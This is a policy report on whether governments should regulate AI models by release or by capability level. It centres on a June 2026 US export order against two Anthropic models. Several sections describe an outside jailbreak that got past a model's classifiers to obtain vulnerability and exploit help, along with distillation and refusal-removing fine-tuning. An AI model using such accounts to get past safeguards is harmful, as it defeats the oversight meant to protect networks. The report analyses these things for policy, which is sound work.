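# Should governments regulate AI models by release or by capability level?

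## What is the difference between regulating a release and regulating a capability?

Governments have begun to restrict some AI models, mainly because people could use them to break into computer systems or make biological and chemical weapons. A government can restrict a particular model that a company has released, or it can set a level of ability and regulate every model that reaches it. The United States took the first approach in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from two models made by the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Rules now in force in California and the European Union do not name specific models.

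These models are dual-use technology, meaning they have both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. A request that helps a hospital find a security flaw in its own network can help a thief break in through the same flaw, so an outright ban on the ability would also hurt defenders.

### What counts as one model

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by training the model on text and other data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. The largest models need roughly 10^26 FLOP. A model version is one trained and named model, such as Claude Fable 5, not including its predecessors, successors or modified copies.

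What customers can do with a model depends on both its weights and the safeguards its developer adds. Developers use refusal training, filters and monitoring to stop users from reaching some of the model's abilities. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards.

A developer can release the same model as several products with different safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described them as the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted and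 is available to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also planned a third version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber ones left in place. An official order that names "Fable 5" therefore refers to a particular set of safeguards as much as to the underlying model.

European regulators instead draw the boundary at the large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that a "model" is hard to define, because developers keep merging weights, compressing them and training one model on another's output. The Commission therefore treats everything the provider later does to the result of that run as the same model. Under this rule, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one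 model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that a provider's own later training never produces a new model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats someone who modifies another company's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

### How the same ability turns up elsewhere

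A dangerous ability is rarely limited to one version of a model. The developer's next model will usually have it too, and a competitor's may soon after. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model at a small fraction of the original cost, can add an ability or remove the refusals that were hiding one. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, can transfer abilities between companies. Anthropic said it has Fable 5's classifiers look for distillation because it fears that near-frontier models will spread without safeguards.

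Better tools can make an old model more capable without changing its weights. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models needed an elaborate helper program to play *Pokémon FireRed*, while Fable 5 finished the game from the screen images alone. It also reports that in the card game *Slay the Spire*, letting the models keep notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. So testing a model without tools can understate what it can do with them, by an amount that differs from model to model.

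Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Nobody can then recall every copy, whereas a developer can switch off a hosted model in an afternoon.

### What sets a rule off

"Regulating by release" has two meanings, and people often switch between them when arguing about it. One is what this report calls version-specific action, a government measure that applies only to one or more named model versions. The June 2026 order was an example.

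Regulating a release can also mean imposing a duty whenever a developer releases anything new. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, works this way. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The duty applies because the model is new, even if no official suspects a problem with it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that American chemicals law has a similar design. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and any substance not on it is "new" and needs clearance.

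A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at a dangerous task, above which a rule applies to any model. The clearest US example is in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed ten days before the action against Anthropic. It directs agencies to build a classified test of cyber capabilities and has the director of the National Security Agency set the threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the section may not be read to authorize mandatory licensing.

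A proxy threshold is a limit on something easier to measure than capability, such as training compute, number of parameters or rank among models. SB 53 applies its release duty only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to its class of models "with systemic risk". Most real rules combine release and capability criteria in similar ways.

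### How US export controls work

The action against Anthropic came through export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, its jurisdiction covers nearly everything in the United States and nearly everything of US origin elsewhere. Most of that can leave the country without permission. BIS gives each entry on its Commerce Control List a classification number and puts whatever is not on the list into a residual class called EAR99. The National Law Review describes a licence as an official authorisation to export an item that cannot be exported freely. According to BIS guidance to industry (2024), whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user.

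BIS can also require a licence without using the list, by sending a company a private "is informed" letter that names the exports covered. The letter binds only the recipient, and ignoring it carries the same penalties as any other breach. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards public rules. The article also describes such a letter as the most likely basis for the June order.

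Export law also applies to transfers inside the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, giving technology or source code to a foreign national there is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The definition excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs.

These regulations fit hosted AI models badly. When a user in Lisbon asks Claude a question, the user receives an answer, but the weights stay on a server in the United States. Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, argues that the user gains access to a capability from across the border rather than possession of a technology. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), he considers it unsettled whether the existing powers cover such access. Open-weight models pose the opposite problem, because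 the regulations generally exempt software that anyone can obtain without restriction, so publishing a model tends to remove it from their scope.

### Four questions, and an invented model

We can see how any of these rules works by asking what triggers it, who must follow it, what ends it, and which similar models it doesn't cover.

| Rule | Trigger | Whom it binds | What ends it | What it misses |
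|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | A letter naming Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | A decision by the Commerce Department | Every other model, including Anthropic's own |
| SB 53 transparency report | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Publication, until the next release | Smaller models; older ones that stay as they were |
| Executive Order 14409 | A score above a classified cyber threshold | Nobody; developers volunteer | The access period, at most 30 days | Developers who stay away; dangers other than cyber |
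| EU systemic-risk class | 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | Providers on the EU market | A successful challenge by the provider | Models below the line that the Commission has not designated |

The differences are clearest when a model changes hands. Suppose an American developer trains a model called Heron with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and government testers find that Heron can break into well-defended networks when its filters are off. Suppose also that four rules are in force: an order naming Heron, a duty to report on each new release, a threshold set at Heron's level of hacking ability, and a compute limit of 10^26 FLOP.

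The developer now sells the same weights under the name Egret, with looser filters. An order that names only Heron does not cover Egret. Officials could send another letter the same day, or could have written "and any model with the same weights" into the original if they had thought of it. The release duty applies if the new filters make Egret a "substantially modified" model, and SB 53 leaves large developers to describe their own test for that. The compute limit covers Egret because it came out of the same training run.

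The capability threshold also covers Egret, but only if the testers switch the filters off. If they test each product as customers receive it, Heron may fall below the threshold and Egret above it, even though their weights are identical. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, dealt with this by covering any model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities, whatever its safeguards. Similarly, the European Commission does not let a provider take a model out of the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards.

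Next, a security firm that has licensed Heron's weights fine-tunes them on records of past break-ins, using 10^24 FLOP, and sells the result under its own name. The order doesn't cover this model because it binds a different company. The compute rules are less clear. The firm used 0.5% of the original compute, far below the one third at which the EU would treat it as the provider of a new model. SB 53 counts the original run together with later fine-tuning, which puts the model over the threshold, but it is debatable whether a firm that did so little of the training is the "frontier developer" who must report. A capability threshold avoids these problems in principle, but somebody must test the fine-tuned copy, and the firm may be slow to request a test.

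Finally, the security firm posts its weights on the internet. The order to Heron's developer does not bind the thousands of people who download them, and export law probably no longer applies. The release duty, if it applies to the firm, produces only one report. Every copy still meets the capability threshold, but the copies are now on strangers' computers, and anyone who removes the remaining refusals will not apply for a licence. A capability rule can therefore do little about open weights unless it is applied before they are published.

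Both kinds of rule can also become outdated as AI improves. The order on Heron lasts until officials lift it, even if ten rivals have caught up. A fixed capability threshold would by then cover all eleven models, and eventually a great many ordinary products. The Commission avoids this by tying "high-impact capabilities" to the most advanced models of the day, so the threshold rises as those models improve. But an ageing Heron could then fall below the threshold while remaining just as good at breaking into networks.

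### The short case for each approach

A government can restrict a named version of a model immediately. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 in the afternoon and announced that same day that it was removing both models. To change a regulatory definition, an American agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and wait. *Legal Considerations* estimates that this takes several months to several years, although agencies can sometimes waive the procedure. An order that names Fable 5 also leaves no doubt about which model it covers, whereas capabilities are much harder to measure than compute, and developers generally cannot measure them until training is over. If officials have misjudged the danger, an order naming one company's model affects only that company and its customers.

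One argument for a capability rule is fairness. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that the items in is-informed letters are not on the control list and are not treated equally. Just Security likewise found no clear reason why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. A capability rule puts the same duty on every developer whose model can do the same thing, and it still applies when better methods produce that capability with less compute.

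Regulating a capability also covers other models that can do the same thing, which matters more for safety. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what had alarmed the government. Anthropic had an obvious interest in arguing this, but if it was right, the order left the same ability available in those models.

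How much the two approaches differ therefore depends on how many models have the dangerous capability. While Heron is the only one, an order naming it and a threshold set at its level cover the same model, and the order takes effect sooner. Once others catch up, the order can remove only Heron's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other available models and tools. SB 53 partly adopts this idea. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model, so a rival chatbot does not count as a source. Export officials have long faced a related question, known as foreign availability, of whether a comparable product exists abroad. If one does, the case for controlling the domestic product is weaker. In such cases, officials fear displacement, in which users, developers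 or harm move from the restricted model to an unrestricted one.

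## What happened when the US restricted two named models in June 2026?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing. That programme lets selected organisations use Anthropic's best hacking models to find and repair flaws in their own software. The Commerce Department restricted both models three days later and lifted the last restrictions on June 30.

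### The three days before the letter

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction of events for Fortune, describes an earlier quarrel over a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

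Project Glasswing caused more friction. Anthropic had released a first Mythos model in April, and the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, as relayed by Herrera and Nolan, one of them was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, some officials wanted the controls before anyone had told them of a jailbreak.

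Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 that gave them information a cyberattacker could use. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday, June 11. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a White House call about something else, but a source in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Herrera and Nolan also report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, though the government acted against only two.

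White House officials asked the NSA to help review the report. The agency said it believed users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On Friday senior officials met to discuss the model, and the administration told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. A person close to the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and was not given a detailed account of the concerns, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

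That afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. The requirement did not stop Anthropic from serving Americans, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

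In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) reports running a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, and the error message included an instruction to use Opus 4.8 instead. Any restriction by nationality would have had much the same result on a service that has a very large number of users and doesn't check their nationality, however many models the restriction covered.

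### Which models the letter covered

The central sentence of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a licence for the export, re-export or domestic transfer "of the Mythos or Fable models to any destination worldwide", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. Harvard Law Review's essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes a passage from the letter that names the models as "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Neither publication quotes any wording about successors, modified copies or other models with the same abilities. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the wide range of transfers that Lutnick covered for these two models, including sending a model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, passing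 it on within one country, and releasing it to a foreign person on American soil.

The shorter phrase, "the Mythos or Fable models", is slightly ambiguous. Without the number 5, it could include the Mythos that Anthropic released in April, or a later Fable. The fuller name suggests a narrower scope, and Anthropic read the order that way, announcing that its other models would stay available. On that reading, the government would have needed a new letter to restrict a Fable 6 or any model from OpenAI or Google. It is less clear whether the order covered a fine-tuned copy of Fable 5, because the quoted wording doesn't specify how much a model can change before it stops being Fable 5.

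Lutnick's reason for including Mythos 5 is less obvious. The Amazon report concerned Fable 5's safeguards, whereas Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and had gone only to a few trusted partners. But the two products share one underlying model, so by naming both, Lutnick covered the shared weights without having to define them.

### The powers Lutnick used

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind American dual-use export controls, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export when BIS sees an unacceptable risk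 that the item will reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The military-intelligence provision is a strange basis for a worldwide ban. The letter required a licence for any foreign person, whether a Dutch accountant or a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual ground to fear foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that fear to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Just Security explains that "is informed" letters ordinarily restrict exports to specific counterparties. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

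Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. They wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, partly answered them at a House hearing in July, where he said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). Officials at State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter. That explanation covers the regulation on military intelligence, but it doesn't obviously cover section 4817, which the four members had asked about.

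The letter applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. That includes Anthropic's own engineers on work visas. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that such a control might exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

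### Is using a model an export?

All of this assumes that Anthropic exports something when a foreigner types a question into Claude. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would restrict Anthropic's foreign staff without affecting ordinary users. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of advanced models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule that May and said it would rescind it.

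A model's outputs do reach the user. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item, and Rozenshtein argues that an answer helping someone build a cyberweapon could meet that definition. This argument would tie the control to what the model can do instead of to its name, but Lutnick did not make it. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter restricts whole models, identifies no controlled item that their outputs would help to build, and concerns answers that don't exist yet.

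That leaves access, which is what Anthropic understood the order to cover. BIS's own earlier statements count against its power to restrict access. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which say that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not enough to count as a release. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its members did not think BIS already had it.

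The government's best reply is probably that distillation makes access look like a slow transfer of the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies such as DeepSeek of distilling its models. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is imperfect because distillation may work rather better than decompiling. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so the concern supports limits on bulk use much more than a ban on a person asking a single question.

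Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face. But Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because American courts have treated published code as protected speech. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

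If remote use is not an export, BIS has no firm power over a hosted model through either this letter or a capability threshold in the export regulations, because both depend on the same definition. But a public rule would make BIS argue the point openly and for every developer at once. For such a rule, Mayer Brown suggests BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category on its control list for items it has not yet classified, to publish the technical parameters that concern the government.

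### Two accounts of why it happened

Officials blamed Anthropic. Lawrence (2026) reported in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that, in a senior official's view, Anthropic's reaction to the warning had brought on the controls and damaged the government's trust. Another official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway: "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork." David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's lead on AI, gave the fullest public account. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks said the government had warned Anthropic and that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled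 the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that what it had seen revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of hacking abilities. It also said that the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before the launch. Anthropic told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

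Anthropic and the government agree that Amazon found a way past the safeguards, and that officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal before they sent the letter. Cai and Haslett describe a frantic 24-hour effort to persuade Anthropic to act voluntarily. Anthropic's complaint that it had no warning seems to concern the time before that Friday. The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered, and on this the evidence made public favours Anthropic. The company had said at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable, and it later found that several older and rival models could do what the Amazon report described. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also said that the abilities in the report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. The government may have had classified evidence to the contrary, but it has not published a technical case.

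Officials gave another explanation on the first night, though it received little attention afterward. One told reporters for Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is a better argument for restricting a named version than any in the dispute about recklessness. If only one model is dangerous, a short delay gives defenders time to prepare, and nobody needs to show that the developer did wrong. However, the argument holds only while other models lack the same ability. It would also justify delaying the next company's equivalent model, but Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber skills.

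Some observers suspected retaliation because the order was selective and came after the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Lutnick could have answered it by publishing a standard and showing that Fable 5 failed while other models passed. The four House members sought this kind of evidence when they asked whether the ability was unique to one model and whether Commerce had tested every model in the same way.

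### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday, June 16. Officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, then led the negotiations while Amodei stayed in the background. People close to the talks said this helped ease tensions, according to The State of AI, a news site.

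On June 26 Lutnick partly relented, telling Brown in a letter that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported the letter. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. The State of AI cites a Reuters count of more than 100 approved companies and institutions. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

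So the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. They could read through a list of a hundred organisations, while anyone with an account could use Fable 5. By this point the measure had become a restriction on who could use one company's product.

Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the behaviour in the Amazon report and blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. The new classifier therefore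 closed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but did little to limit access to that ability.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, and Anthropic had reason to pick the most flattering phrase. Still, if CAISI thought so well of the original safeguards, it is hard to see what justified an emergency order, unless officials believed that any gap at all was too much for a model this capable.

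Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It promised to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, to set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and to work with the rest of the industry on a voluntary security standard, including a shared scale for jailbreak severity.

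*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick justified lifting the controls by citing these commitments and a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. The commitments include working with the government on release protocols for current and future models, so they extend beyond the two models the order covered. They apply only to Anthropic, and Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks them or if circumstances change.

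Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, welcomed the result but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The settlement supports his criticism. Lutnick had published no test that Anthropic could pass to have the restrictions lifted, so the two sides had to negotiate one, and another company in the same position would have to negotiate from scratch.

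### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to its approved users, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners at the government's request. In its announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI described a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government" and called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider availability in the coming weeks. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported for NPR, in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the model's users.

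OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, after more testing. In *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, Hogue-Spears quotes a White House official who insisted that "no such permission is required or granted". That was formally true, because Executive Order 14409, the June 2 order on voluntary testing, gives nobody the power to demand a licence, and no export letter named GPT-5.6. But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to shut down its best models, and it held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days.

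For a few weeks, the government restricted access to the newest models from two leading American developers, using an order for one and a request for the other. The request was much less disruptive. OpenAI's customers had not yet built anything on GPT-5.6, so nobody's software stopped working, and the company could plan its launch around the delay. The request was also harder to challenge. Legion LegalTech could ask a judge to vacate the order, but a customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June had no order to contest, because OpenAI had chosen to go along with the request. Axios reported that OpenAI called the government reviews unsustainable.

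Like the order, the request targeted a specific version. It covered GPT-5.6 but not OpenAI's older models, such as GPT-5.5, which Anthropic had said could do what alarmed the government. However, the request came before release, when a delay can still keep a new ability out of general use. The order against Fable 5 came three days after the model's public release.

### What the government kept

At the July hearing, Kessler denied that Jassy's warning had decided the matter. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he said it was CAISI's job. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's report of what CAISI thought of the safeguards, though both could be true if CAISI rated the filters highly but considered the underlying model very dangerous.

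Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward when the testing scheme was voluntary. Kessler answered that developers who stay away have now seen that his bureau can restrict the spread of their models by other means. Under that policy the two approaches depend on each other, because the executive order sets a capability threshold but makes compliance voluntary, and the threat of a letter about a particular model gives developers a reason to comply. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

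Chinese officials were also considering controls that month. Hogue-Spears reports that the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

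## Can older, open or fine-tuned models do the same things?

Anthropic's main defence in June was that other models could already do what had alarmed the government. The evidence supports this for the behaviour that Amazon's researchers reported, but mostly not for the full abilities of Mythos 5. However, open-weight models have been catching up within months.

### The behaviour Amazon reported

Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same work to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, including GPT-5.4, several older versions of Claude and Claude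 Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model that had been public since October 2025.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product during a dispute, and its post gives no prompts or success rates, so a model that "could" find a flaw may have found it every time or once in fifty tries. Still, the claim is specific, names competitors' models and would be easy to refute. If the claim is true, people could have got this particular help from a public model eight months before the June order.

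The tests are much weaker evidence about Mythos 5. Anthropic says Fable 5's filters block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon jailbreak only unlocked requests within that margin. A model can do at least what it does after a narrow jailbreak, and may be able to do far more. In the same post, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. So Haiku 4.5 could match what Amazon saw even if no other model could match Mythos 5 with its filters off. An official who feared that a wider jailbreak would follow had reason to care about the comparison with Mythos 5.

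### How to measure marginal risk

To estimate a model's marginal risk, a tester picks a dangerous task and a kind of user, defined by skill, budget and time. The marginal risk for that task and user is how much more often the user succeeds with the new model than with the best alternative they could actually get. Anthropic has proposed a similar comparison for rating jailbreaks. Its first criterion, "capability gain", gives a low score if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can already do the same thing. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak enables, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it.

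The answer depends heavily on whether the tester leaves a closed model's safeguards on. Government testers usually switch them off because they want to know the most a model can do. But a member of the public who asks Fable 5 for hacking help normally gets an answer from Opus 4.8, or no answer at all. An open-weight model that trails Mythos 5 by six months may therefore be the best hacking tool available to the public.

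The method can miss risk that builds up when regulators apply it to one release after another. If ten models come out in a row, each slightly better at hacking than the last, each looks acceptable because it adds little marginal risk. Yet the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. A tester can catch this by also comparing each model with the tools that existed on a fixed date.

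### Can small models find the flaws credited to Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, and published examples of flaws it had found, including a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in another, OpenBSD. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, then tested whether much smaller models could find the same flaws.

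In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE extracted the faulty FreeBSD function, told eight models where its data came from and asked them to assess it. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b recovered the whole chain of reasoning behind it. Another open model, Qwen3 32B, judged the same code to be sound.

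A reader, Chase Brower, pointed out a problem with the FreeBSD result. When he gave one of the small models the repaired version of the function, it still reported a vulnerability. A model that calls all code faulty would get a perfect score on AISLE's first test. AISLE then ran six of the models three times each on the repaired code, and only gpt-oss-120b got it right every time. Three of the others were wrong in every run.

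Pointing a model at the faulty function removes most of the work of finding the flaw. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the system, has roughly 35,000 source files. If a model wrongly flagged one in ten of the files without flaws, somebody would have to sort the few real flaws from about 3,500 false reports. Selecting the function also tells the model, in effect, that it contains something worth finding. And some flaws depend on code in several places, so a model searching on its own has to work out which pieces belong together.

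Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measures part of this difference. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models either the whole file or just the faulty function and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times each. With the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two of eight attempts, and the other models never did. With the function alone, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the vulnerability in every attempt. The open models did worse, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus explained the key mechanism in six of eight attempts. Expensive closed models did almost as badly as open ones on the whole-file test, so it is weak evidence of a gap between the two.

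Fort's next experiment, described in *System Over Model*, used small models in a simple scanner that goes through a program file by file. A cheap model first writes a briefing on the file, a second request looks for common kinds of memory error, and several more rounds challenge any findings. Given the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file, gpt-oss-120b found the flaw in all three runs, the smaller gpt-oss-20b in two and Qwen3 32B in one. The scanner also mostly reported nothing on the repaired file.

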